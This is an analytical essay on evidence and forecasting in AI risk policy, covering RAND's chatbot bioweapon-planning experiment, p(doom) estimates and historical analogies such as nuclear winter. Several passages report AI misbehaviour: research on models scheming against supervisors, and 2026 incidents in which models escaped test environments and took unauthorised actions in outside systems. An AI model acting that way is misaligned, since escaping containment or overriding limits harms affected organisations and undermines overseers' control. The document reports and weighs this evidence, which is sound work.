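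The last charge was that outside groups "hide behind secrecy" and fail to give evidence. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a full account of a biological attack plan would help an attacker. But it can also hide weak work or a company's commercial interests. A government can check the evidence by sending its own specialists to read the material in confidence. If an adviser refuses even that, officials have good reason for doubt.

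NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had not made any decisions. Five days after the letter, the agency asked the public for advice on standards for testing AI models, although AIPressRoom could not establish whether the letter prompted the request. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a nonprofit that tests AI systems, welcomed the letter and said there was "AI governance hype" as well as AI hype. None of the charges implies that AI is safe, and at least one signatory wanted more government testing. AIP reported that Jay Obernolte later planned a bill to give the institute's successor a legal basis.

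### RAND's experiments on biological attacks

In a later version of the same news story, *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), RAND's spokeswoman, Erin Dick, replied that the committee had misrepresented the report and that it had gone through RAND's usual checks, including peer review. RAND's *Research Integrity* describes these checks as exacting, but RAND runs them on its own work, whereas a journal chooses reviewers who are independent of the author. So both sides could be right about the facts. An official who hears that a study has passed internal review can ask who chose the reviewers, whether any came from outside and whether they could have stopped publication.

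The committee's description fits an interim study that RAND published in October 2023. The study described a method and some troubling answers from chatbots, but had no results yet on whether those answers would help an attacker more than a search engine would. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) published that comparison three months later in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, and gave the committee's request for better test methods as one reason for the work.

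They put researchers into teams of three. Each team played a group such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist faction and had seven weeks to write an attack plan. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two chatbots. Four biologists and four security specialists then scored each plan from 1 to 9 on whether its biology and its operations would work. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two, which falls sharply if either score is low.

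The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and the teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the chatbots of summer 2023 could not plan such an attack.

Twelve teams are too few to rule out a modest effect. The published statistics imply a margin of about one point in either direction, so the chatbots could have made the plans anywhere from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. A team's skills seemed to matter more. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or chatbots produced the worst and third-worst of all fifteen plans. Another extra team, skilled at getting past a chatbot's safeguards, produced the best plan, but did so mainly by reading scientific papers, and only four specialists scored the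 plan. One of the chatbots refused so many questions that the experiment tested its safeguards as much as its knowledge. The teams also did no laboratory work, which the researchers expected to be harder than planning.

The report also contains an error that RAND's reviewers missed. It states that biological weapons featured in 36 of 209,706 recorded terrorist attacks and gives this as 0.0001%, when the correct figure is about 0.017%. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, but anyone can find it by redoing the division, which is an argument for letting outsiders check the work.

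Other research at the time reached similar conclusions. OpenAI tested people working alone and concluded that its GPT-4 model gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought even this might be an overstatement, because the participants had only gathered information and had not made anything. Other critics argued that OpenAI had understated the uplift by using a statistical correction that changed which results counted as significant.

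These results soon went out of date. By January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* found that newer models could write better plans than people with a relevant doctorate, and noted that OpenAI had raised its rating of the biological risk from low to medium. In August 2026 RAND published nine strategies for reducing the risk, and Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarised the risk as potentially catastrophic but manageable. A legislator would be wrong to cite the 2024 experiment today as proof that chatbots are harmless, and an advocate would have been wrong to cite the chatbot answers of October 2023 as proof that they were dangerous.

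RAND gained some credibility by publishing a result that favoured the sceptics. It had taken more than $15 million in 2023 from a donor worried about this kind of risk, and an organisation that only wanted to please the donor could have left the result unpublished. Officials can ask any research group for its most recent finding that went against its own position.

### A closed research culture

The habit of citing friends has social causes. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions as places where the community forms its ideas. These reinforce one another. A student might pick up the field's assumptions on a forum, get career advice from people who share them, and then enter a competition whose judges share them too. Criticism can become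 rare without anyone acting in bad faith, because people who reject the assumptions tend not to join. This explains how a community could come to hold a belief on thin evidence, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. The physicists who built the atomic bomb were also a small group who lived and worked together, and they were right that it could be built.

Academics make a similar complaint in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the outlet Transformer, whose main funder also funds much of the AI safety field. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, said that academics used to view AI safety people with suspicion, as they would a religious recruiter. Language technology researchers complained that newcomers kept rediscovering methods that had already been published.

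People in the field mostly say that formal publication is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. David Krueger, the professor who thought the field too timid, collected other explanations from his colleagues in 2023. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write papers for machine-learning conferences, and that they were too busy.

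Outside critics can catch mistakes that sympathetic colleagues miss. Transformer describes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its aims from the people supervising it. The paper compared experiments on scheming with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes, when researchers read too much into the animals' behavior. It treated the danger as serious and called for better experiments. It also noted that a small, overlapping set of people had written most of the papers reporting scheming, and that all of them already expected very powerful AI soon.

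Academic review would not fix all of this. So many reviewers in computer science now hand their work to ChatGPT that ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has condemned the practice. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) recalls that when psychologists repeated 100 studies from prestigious journals, only 36% of the repeats found a significant effect in the same direction. Another project set out to repeat 193 experiments in cancer biology, also from published papers, but managed only 50, and the effects were on average 85% smaller than in the originals.

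Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams therefore recommend larger samples, publishing negative results, and preregistration, which means publicly recording the hypothesis and method before the experiment. Preregistration would be especially helpful for AI tests, because a researcher can try hundreds of prompts in an afternoon and report only the three that produced alarming behaviour. Readers can only detect this if they know what the researcher set out to do.

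*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a 2026 paper by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, proposes a fuller set of rules. It sets out eight principles with a scoring guide, and four levels of disclosure for findings that are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full. In a pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited a replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The pilot can't give a precise rate, because it covered only ten papers and Navaie, who proposed the rules, also coded them. Even so, Navaie calculates that the true share of papers with independent checks is unlikely to be above 28%.

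Navaie's rules are strictest on claims of safety. One good example that others can repeat is enough to show that a model can do something harmful, but no finite number of tests can show that it will never do so under any conditions. A company that calls its model safe therefore has a heavier burden of proof than a researcher who reports harmful behavior, and officials should require more than a press release from either.

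Secrecy inside companies can also hide bad news. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff scrutinized researchers' papers, mostly for how they would look, and held claims about the technology's benefits to a much lower standard than claims about its harms. This is one anonymous account, but if it is typical, the companies' published research makes AI look safer than their own staff think it is, whereas people who suspect the companies of hype would expect it to exaggerate the danger.

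### Sources cited in public comments

Complaints about weak evidence are easier to judge when compared with what everyone else submits. When an American agency considers a rule, anyone can send it a written comment. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. The researchers collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing copies from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages. They used language models to find the citations, and the models scored between 0.81 and 0.86 out of 1 when checked against documents labelled by hand.

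A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table compares comments from others with business comments of the same length. The last column gives the share of cited research that came from the commenter's own organisation.

| Commenter | All citations (business = 1) | Research articles (business = 1) | Own work as share of research cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.6% |
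| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | Not given |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13 | 1.6% |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 15.6% |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 3.39 | 13.7% |
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | 40.3% |

In the comments, businesses relied mostly on websites and cited less research than universities and civil society did. Tran and colleagues therefore found little sign of firms gaining control of regulators by swamping them with technical material, as earlier scholars had warned they could. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited far more law and government documents.

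Preprints, which are papers made public before peer review, accounted for 41.9% of the 4,451 citations to research articles. The share ranged from 26.4% among trade associations to 51.0% among civil society organisations, but there was no reliable difference between types of commenter after accounting for the length of comments and the habits of individual organisations. Of the 921 different preprints, 43.5% had later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and some of the rest were too recent to have had time to do so. An official who refused to read preprints would miss a large part of the evidence from every type of commenter, including companies.

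Of 779 commenters, 55.8% also cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them produced 54.8% of all 3,817 self-citations. The 38 were thirteen civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64.1% of it was in preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. The paper suggests further study of this pattern.

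The study only partly addresses the House committee's complaint about AI safety groups citing one another. It counts these groups with every other nonprofit that wrote in, not as a separate category. It also counts a citation as a self-citation only when an organisation cites itself, so a safety nonprofit that cited only other safety nonprofits would be recorded as having none.

Tran and colleagues also call civil society organisations honest brokers, Pielke's term for people who lay out the range of choices, because these organisations cite many kinds of source. That seems too generous, since a campaigner can cite fifty sources that all support one policy. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record which policies the comments favoured. They also did not check whether the cited works supported the claims. An official with half an hour could pick three footnotes at random and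 check whether the sources support the claims.

### How much proof to require

Representative Ted Lieu once said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI systems. By 2024 he was co-chairing the House task force on AI, and he told Politico that before legislating, "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm." Obernolte, the other chair, said that colleagues had become more realistic and rejected licences for frontier models. IBM, Meta and their allies had spent months making the same case to Congress. Lieu's question was still fair, because legislators need to know the specific harm before they can write a duty, a penalty or an exemption.

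Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave the main reply to such demands in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agreed that policy needs evidence, but argued that too high a standard makes governments neglect risks that are new, hard to measure or visible mainly to the companies that cause them. They pointed to tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries asked for more research to delay regulation. They proposed that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, and listed fifteen aims for such rules, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

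The tobacco comparison supports only part of their argument. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had reviewed thousands of studies and concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the industry was stalling after the harm had been proven. Nobody had comparable proof that AI would cause a catastrophe. The comparison does show that a call for evidence can be insincere, and there are signs of this in AI policy too. Tran and colleagues point out that the businesses that ask for evidence-based policy give regulators less evidence than almost anyone else.

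Rishi Bommasani and nineteen colleagues were more conciliatory in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in Science in 2025. The group included Fei-Fei Li and Arvind Narayanan, who are much less worried about extinction than many in the AI safety community. They wanted scientific understanding, not hype, to guide policy, and they wanted policy to help produce evidence faster. They favoured testing before release, more openness about companies' safety practices, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for independent researchers who probe the models.

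California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are roughly what both groups had in mind, but such laws have drawbacks. Companies have to pay staff to write incident reports, and whoever designs the forms decides which dangers the government will learn about. For example, the government won't learn about discrimination from a form that covers only cyberattacks.

The two papers leave a harder problem unsolved. Evidence-gathering rules work for harms that begin small and leave time for correction. Some in the AI safety community fear a harm whose first clear evidence would be the disaster itself, so they don't accept a reporting duty as a substitute for a pause. Their opponents reply that the same reasoning would justify stopping almost any new technology, since nobody can prove that a disaster won't happen. More data may not settle this, because the two sides also disagree about how bad it would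 be to halt AI by mistake. An official can at least press advocates of a pause to say what result, by what date, would count against their fear, and press sceptics to say what result short of a catastrophe would be enough to act on.

### What the incidents of 2026 added

Between July and October 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their models had escaped test environments or taken unauthorised actions in other organisations' systems. Nineteen House members asked the Speaker on 10 August to schedule hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, MeriTalk reported. By September, Lieu was promoting his "kill switch" bill, which addresses the danger of an AI agent that its operators cannot stop. That danger is much more specific than the scenarios offered in 2024. His public statements don't establish whether the incidents changed his mind.

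Until that summer, most evidence that AI agents would ignore limits came from experiments that safety researchers had designed. A sceptic could say that the researchers had provoked the behaviour, much as the ape trainers had done. The incidents are harder to explain this way because nobody staged them. They also affected outside organisations, such as Hugging Face, that could check a company's account against their own records. Navaie found that the research papers lacked this kind of independent check.

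They are strong evidence only that capable agents sometimes pursue a task by means their developers did not intend, and that the developers' barriers do not always hold. The researchers who predicted this deserve credit.

The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction. To end humanity, an AI system would also have to survive discovery, resist shutdown, gain control of enough resources and use them to do harm from which people could not recover. None of the incidents came near this. Several happened during tests of hacking ability, in which developers had told the models to attack something, so a model that attacked the wrong target had not necessarily formed hostile aims of its own. Carelessness, such as leaving a test machine connected to the internet, also explains part of what happened. Evidence favours one theory over another only if the first predicts it better,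 and someone who thinks AI is just another kind of unreliable software could also have predicted a summer of break-ins.

The disclosures also omit the total number of test runs, so nobody outside the companies can work out how often such failures occur or whether newer models fail more often. Failure rates are a more useful topic for a hearing than whether a catastrophe is near.

### Nuclear winter

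The scientists who warned of a nuclear winter in 1983 had no past incidents to cite and could not test their prediction by experiment. They argued that a nuclear war would set cities on fire and that the smoke would spread around the world, block the sun and ruin harvests. Richard Turco, Owen Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, whose study is known by their initials as TTAPS, calculated that a war fought with several thousand megatons of explosive power could lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C.

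The public heard about the results before most scientists could read the paper. Sagan, then the most famous astronomer in the United States, described them on 30 October 1983 in Parade, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. A conference in Washington opened the next day, and the paper appeared in Science on 23 December. Around a hundred scientists had reviewed the work at a closed meeting in April, but Parade's readers could not judge that review, and researchers who had not attended had to wait almost two months to check the details. Meanwhile, Sagan used the results in Foreign Affairs to argue for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. In a companion article to the paper, a group of biologists wrote that human extinction could not be excluded.

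The TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, without winds, seasons or the warmth of the oceans. The TTAPS team acknowledged these simplifications, but the magazine version made a much stronger impression than the caveats. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research published *Nuclear Winter Reappraised*, also in Foreign Affairs. Their three-dimensional model included the missing factors and predicted milder, shorter cooling, more like autumn than winter. They now considered the risk of extinction vanishingly small, though they still expected serious damage to farming, even in countries far from the war.

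Earlier peer review would probably not have prevented the embarrassment, since the TTAPS paper passed peer review. A rival team with a better model corrected its estimate. The scientists could have controlled how firmly they presented a first estimate and how soon they tied it to a policy.

The scientists who had warned of nuclear winter lost standing. Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in Nature in 1986 that research on the subject had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity. Conservative writers treated studies that predicted milder effects as proof that the idea had been disarmament propaganda. The Pentagon had instead accepted, in a 1985 report to Congress, that a nuclear war might disrupt the climate, and concluded that this was one more reason for the Reagan administration's existing policies, including missile defence. Then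 in 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming across South Asia. Most of the smoke stayed too low to do so, and Sagan later counted the forecast among his mistakes.

Later research also challenged the milder results. In 2007 Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov used a modern climate model to study a war that put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the atmosphere. In the model, sunlight heated the smoke, which rose so high that it stayed up for years. The average global temperature fell by 7 to 8 degrees and was still 4 degrees below normal after a decade, a much longer winter than anyone had calculated in the 1980s. Officials would have been equally mistaken to treat the first figures as settled in 1983 or to decide in 1986 that the scare was over.

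Specialists still disagree about how much smoke burning cities would produce and how high it would rise. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot reached the upper atmosphere to cause a nuclear winter. Robock's group replied that the simulation had assumed too little fuel for the fires.

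## Stating how likely and how soon

The scientists who predicted a nuclear winter could show critics the model behind their temperatures, but people who state a probability of AI catastrophe seldom have one. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He is a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, so officials have good reason to take notice. But he wrote that he was not claiming precision, and officials would be wrong to read the figure as a measurement. It reflects his view that several basic debates about AI are still open, and he does not expect anyone to settle them before it is too late to change course.

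### What the number rests on

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for working out such a figure, or p(doom). Each person estimates it by weighing up how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to align, how well governments will respond and what could go wrong. Some count only human extinction as doom, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control over the future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single probability can be informative if the period, outcome, supporting evidence and assumptions about how people will deploy AI are clear.

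Few public estimates come with all of this. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, have mentioned figures of about 10–25% in interviews. In March 2026, users of Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points.

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected more systematic estimates. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks back at a tournament it held in 2022 for 169 specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political events. The institute now also surveys a standing panel, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's views from May and June 2026.

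| Who | Outcome | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | AI kills everyone | Depends on the next two to ten years | About 50% |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | AI kills everyone | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Metaculus users | AI causes extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | About 3% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
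| AI experts, 2026 panel, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel, if progress is rapid | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |

Hubinger and the panel both gave a figure of 10%, but for very different forecasts. Hubinger was estimating the chance that everyone would die within a decade. The panel's figure was for a disaster at any time this century that most people might survive, and it applied only to a scenario in which AI had advanced very fast by 2030.

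Some of the spread comes from how people build their estimates. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things: somebody builds AI that surpasses people, it has the wrong aims, the safeguards fail, it gains enough power to do fatal harm, and nobody stops it. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone who gives each step 50% gets 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A moderate disagreement about each step therefore produces about a tenfold difference in the final estimate.

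In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates used conditional steps like these to estimate a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates also warned that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and preferred to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. Officials should be careful with that advice, because how much to spend on prevention depends on the expected loss, which is the average probability of a disaster multiplied by the average loss if it happens. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.2% or 20%, the decision depends on the average of about 10%, even though there is a one-in-two chance that the true figure is 0.2%.

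The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which people worried about AI debated with sceptics. The groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and neither moved much. The organisers looked for near-term events that might settle the argument, and expected one of the best they found to close the gap by about one point. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm, which included mass misery as well as population collapse and extinction. They therefore disagreed partly about how soon the harm would come and how bad it would be.

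### The objection from Narayanan and Kapoor

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They were concerned about legitimacy, because a government that forbids a company to release a model owes the company a reason, and the forecaster has to supply it. They did not object to forecasting as an academic activity.

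They looked at three ways to justify a number. One is to use a reference class, a set of similar cases, as an insurer does when it works out a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Human extinction caused by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these can be used to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligence or to lose control of it. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low figure, but that figure would apply only to present technology.

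Forecasters can use a tested theory when they have no past cases to draw on. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out civilisation, but astronomers can count thousands of small impacts, extrapolate to large ones, and use physics to estimate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. No comparable theory exists for technical progress or the behaviour of governments, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. An official might still trust that judgment if the forecaster had a good record.

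Narayanan and Kapoor used a thought experiment to show that a forecaster's track record cannot reveal skill at judging very rare events. In it, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1% and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. The two differ on only about one question in a hundred, and even there their scores are almost the same. If the lowest figure is ε, their average scores differ by roughly ε² under the logarithmic rule, a common way of scoring forecasts. Luck contributes an error of about √(0.1/N) after N questions, so detecting the difference takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts. When ε is 1%, that is about a hundred million forecasts, or about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

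They also suspected that the published figures are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to round up. Officials may also interpret the numbers differently from experts. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

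*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public arguments about AI risk, identified two speakers who thought that a probability is valid only if the event has happened before and its mechanism is known. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can put probabilities on unique events, but they object to using estimates of AI risk to restrict people's freedom.

Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development was unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate that risk. They had recommended policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader thought policies should also help if it is high. This objection is hard to answer, because a government that leaves AI alone is also assuming something about the probability, even if it never states the assumption.

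*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, defends numbers because they let people track who is usually right about AI progress. Vague warnings make that difficult. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That could mean 2% or 40%, and six months or five years, so an official could never say that Christiano had been wrong.

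Another reader pointed out that a p(doom) does not show how much a given law would change the risk, a problem that matters more to a legislator. Astronomers can state the risk from an asteroid first and discuss prevention afterwards, because its course is set before anyone intervenes. AI has no obvious baseline without prevention, because developers work on control as part of making a product. A legislator who hears "10%" could ask what the figure would be if the bill passed. If the answer is 9%, the bill would lower the risk by one percentage point, and legislators can debate whether that estimate is believable and whether the reduction is worth the cost.

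### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers in the 1970s did have a model for estimating how often a reactor would melt down. Too few power reactors had run for long enough to measure this directly, so in 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, to lead the calculation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulating reactors, published the resulting Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) in October 1975.

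Rasmussen's team drew event trees, which start with a fault such as a broken cooling pipe and branch at each safety system, depending on whether it works. The engineers estimated the chance of failure at each branch with a fault tree, which works backwards from the failed system to the stuck valves, broken pumps and human errors that could cause it. Industry had records of how often valves and pumps fail. The team combined these figures to get each system's chance of failure, then multiplied the chances along each path. If a pipe broke once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling failed once in 100 attempts, both would happen together once in 100,000 years. Adding up all the paths to a melted core gave a chance of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one meltdown every 200 years for a hundred reactors.

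This multiplication assumes that one failure does not make the next more likely. In March 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cables, which knocked out several safety systems at once. The study tried to allow for failures with a common cause, but it had little data on them. Its charts gave the probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. The summary, which far more people read than the technical volumes, claimed that accidents at a hundred reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill a thousand people.

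After complaints in Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in September 1978. The group praised the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated" the margins of error and that the summary described the study poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. On 28 March a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

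American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. At the estimated rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2%. One accident can't establish a rate, but it was reasonable to trust the estimate less afterwards. The accident did support the fault-tree analysis. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on, and Three Mile Island involved both a small leak and human error. Regulators used the method more after the accident.

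AI safety researchers could use the method too, and an official could act on a list of ways a safeguard might fail without trusting the overall probability. But multiplying the failure probabilities of separate safeguards would be even less reliable than it was for reactors, because an AI agent, unlike a valve, can search for weaknesses, and after finding a way past one safeguard it may well use the same skill on the others.

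### How AI forecasts have fared

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do can be scored soon after they are made. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four tests of AI ability, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for specialists. Both groups had overestimated progress in green technology, such as cheap hydrogen, so they were not simply pessimistic about new technology. Across the 38 questions resolved by then, the two groups were about equally accurate.

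In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. What the leaders promised within six months generally took six to eighteen months. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list of open questions in mathematics, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

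Todd had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so the results vindicate Todd as well as the company leaders. But Todd also reported some forecasts that were badly wrong. One put AI's 2026 score on a hard mathematics test at 32%, but AI had scored 94% by September.

The institute's panel had similar trouble. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey held in April and May. Experts expected that by the end of the year, AI would be able to complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The same experts still expected AI to be able to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical job by about 2050, assuming this happens this century.

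The best-known scenario for fast progress is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent, and in one of two endings it kills everyone. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had read it. Critics attacked the calculations, and some objected that one of the growth curves would give an early date almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. The newsletter Understanding AI described a Berkeley conference where many people shared the scenario's outlook, and contrasted them with sceptics who consider AI practically useless.

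Todd cites an estimate by the scenario's authors that events have moved at 70–90% of its pace, which would put the world two to five months behind it after eighteen months. Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period, though the authors made this estimate of their own work. They had expected the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. They had presented 2027 as the most likely year and a later date as their middle estimate, but the title made the difference easy to miss. They have since revised their dates more than once, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier.

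None of this shows that the story's frightening ending is right. In the story, the catastrophe comes after AI has automated research, so that prediction can't be tested yet. The people who expected fast progress were right about one of several steps, and deserve more trust about that step. Todd points out that most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

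In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how worried they were about existential risk. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts. The analysis found that pooled forecasts were generally well calibrated, meaning that events given a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time, but that they had systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. AI systems now forecast ordinary events as well as the best people do. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026), who is also a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks the main open question is how far that skill declines on less ordinary events.

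Capability does bear on harm indirectly. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if AI progresses rapidly as if it progresses slowly. The fivefold difference is itself a guess, but anyone who accepts their reasoning should worry more if AI progresses faster than they expected. The panel's forecast of smaller disasters will be a better test of it. Experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least fifty people or did $100 billion of damage. They thought that if such an event happened at all, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Together these estimates imply a chance of roughly 15% by 2031.

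### What quiet years do to a warning

An official can work out how much to discount a warning when nothing happens. Suppose one expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% a year and another at 1% a year, and the official gives each an even chance of being right. The first expert's figure implies a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of getting through five years safely. The second implies 0.99⁵, or 95%. If five years pass without a catastrophe, belief in the higher figure should fall to

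0.59 ÷ (0.59 + 0.95) ≈ 0.38, or 38%.

The first expert has lost some credibility but is far from refuted. Belief in the 10% figure would fall to one in ten only after about 23 quiet years.

Now suppose the first expert had instead announced a 90% chance of catastrophe within the five years. That forecast left only a 10% chance of a quiet period, so belief in it should fall to

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.95) ≈ 0.10, or 10%.

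The bolder warning loses as much credibility in five quiet years as the milder one would in 23. In this respect, the anonymous lawmaker was right that extreme predictions damage the people who make them, at least when the predicted date is near. Hubinger's figure of over 10% in ten years works out at a little over 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly, so five quiet years would be almost no evidence against it. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. A quiet 2030 would not prove that wrong either, but many people would remember the statement as a failed prediction.

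Real risks change from year to year. Most people who fear advanced AI think the danger grows as models improve, so a safe year with weak models gives an official less evidence of safety than a safe year with strong ones. That is a fair argument if the expert makes it beforehand, but an expert who makes it only after a deadline has passed is protecting a failed forecast. Quiet years may also follow because a government took the expert's advice. To keep that explanation from becoming an excuse, experts need to say at the start what they expect to happen if the government does nothing.

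Forecasting extinction can also harm a forecaster's record but never improve it, because nobody would survive to see that the forecast was right. Forecasters can earn credit only by predicting earlier events, such as an AI agent copying itself to another company's computers. Their predictions have to be specific enough that a sceptic would agree when the events had happened, and it helps if they include a date and a probability.

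### Words, numbers and trust

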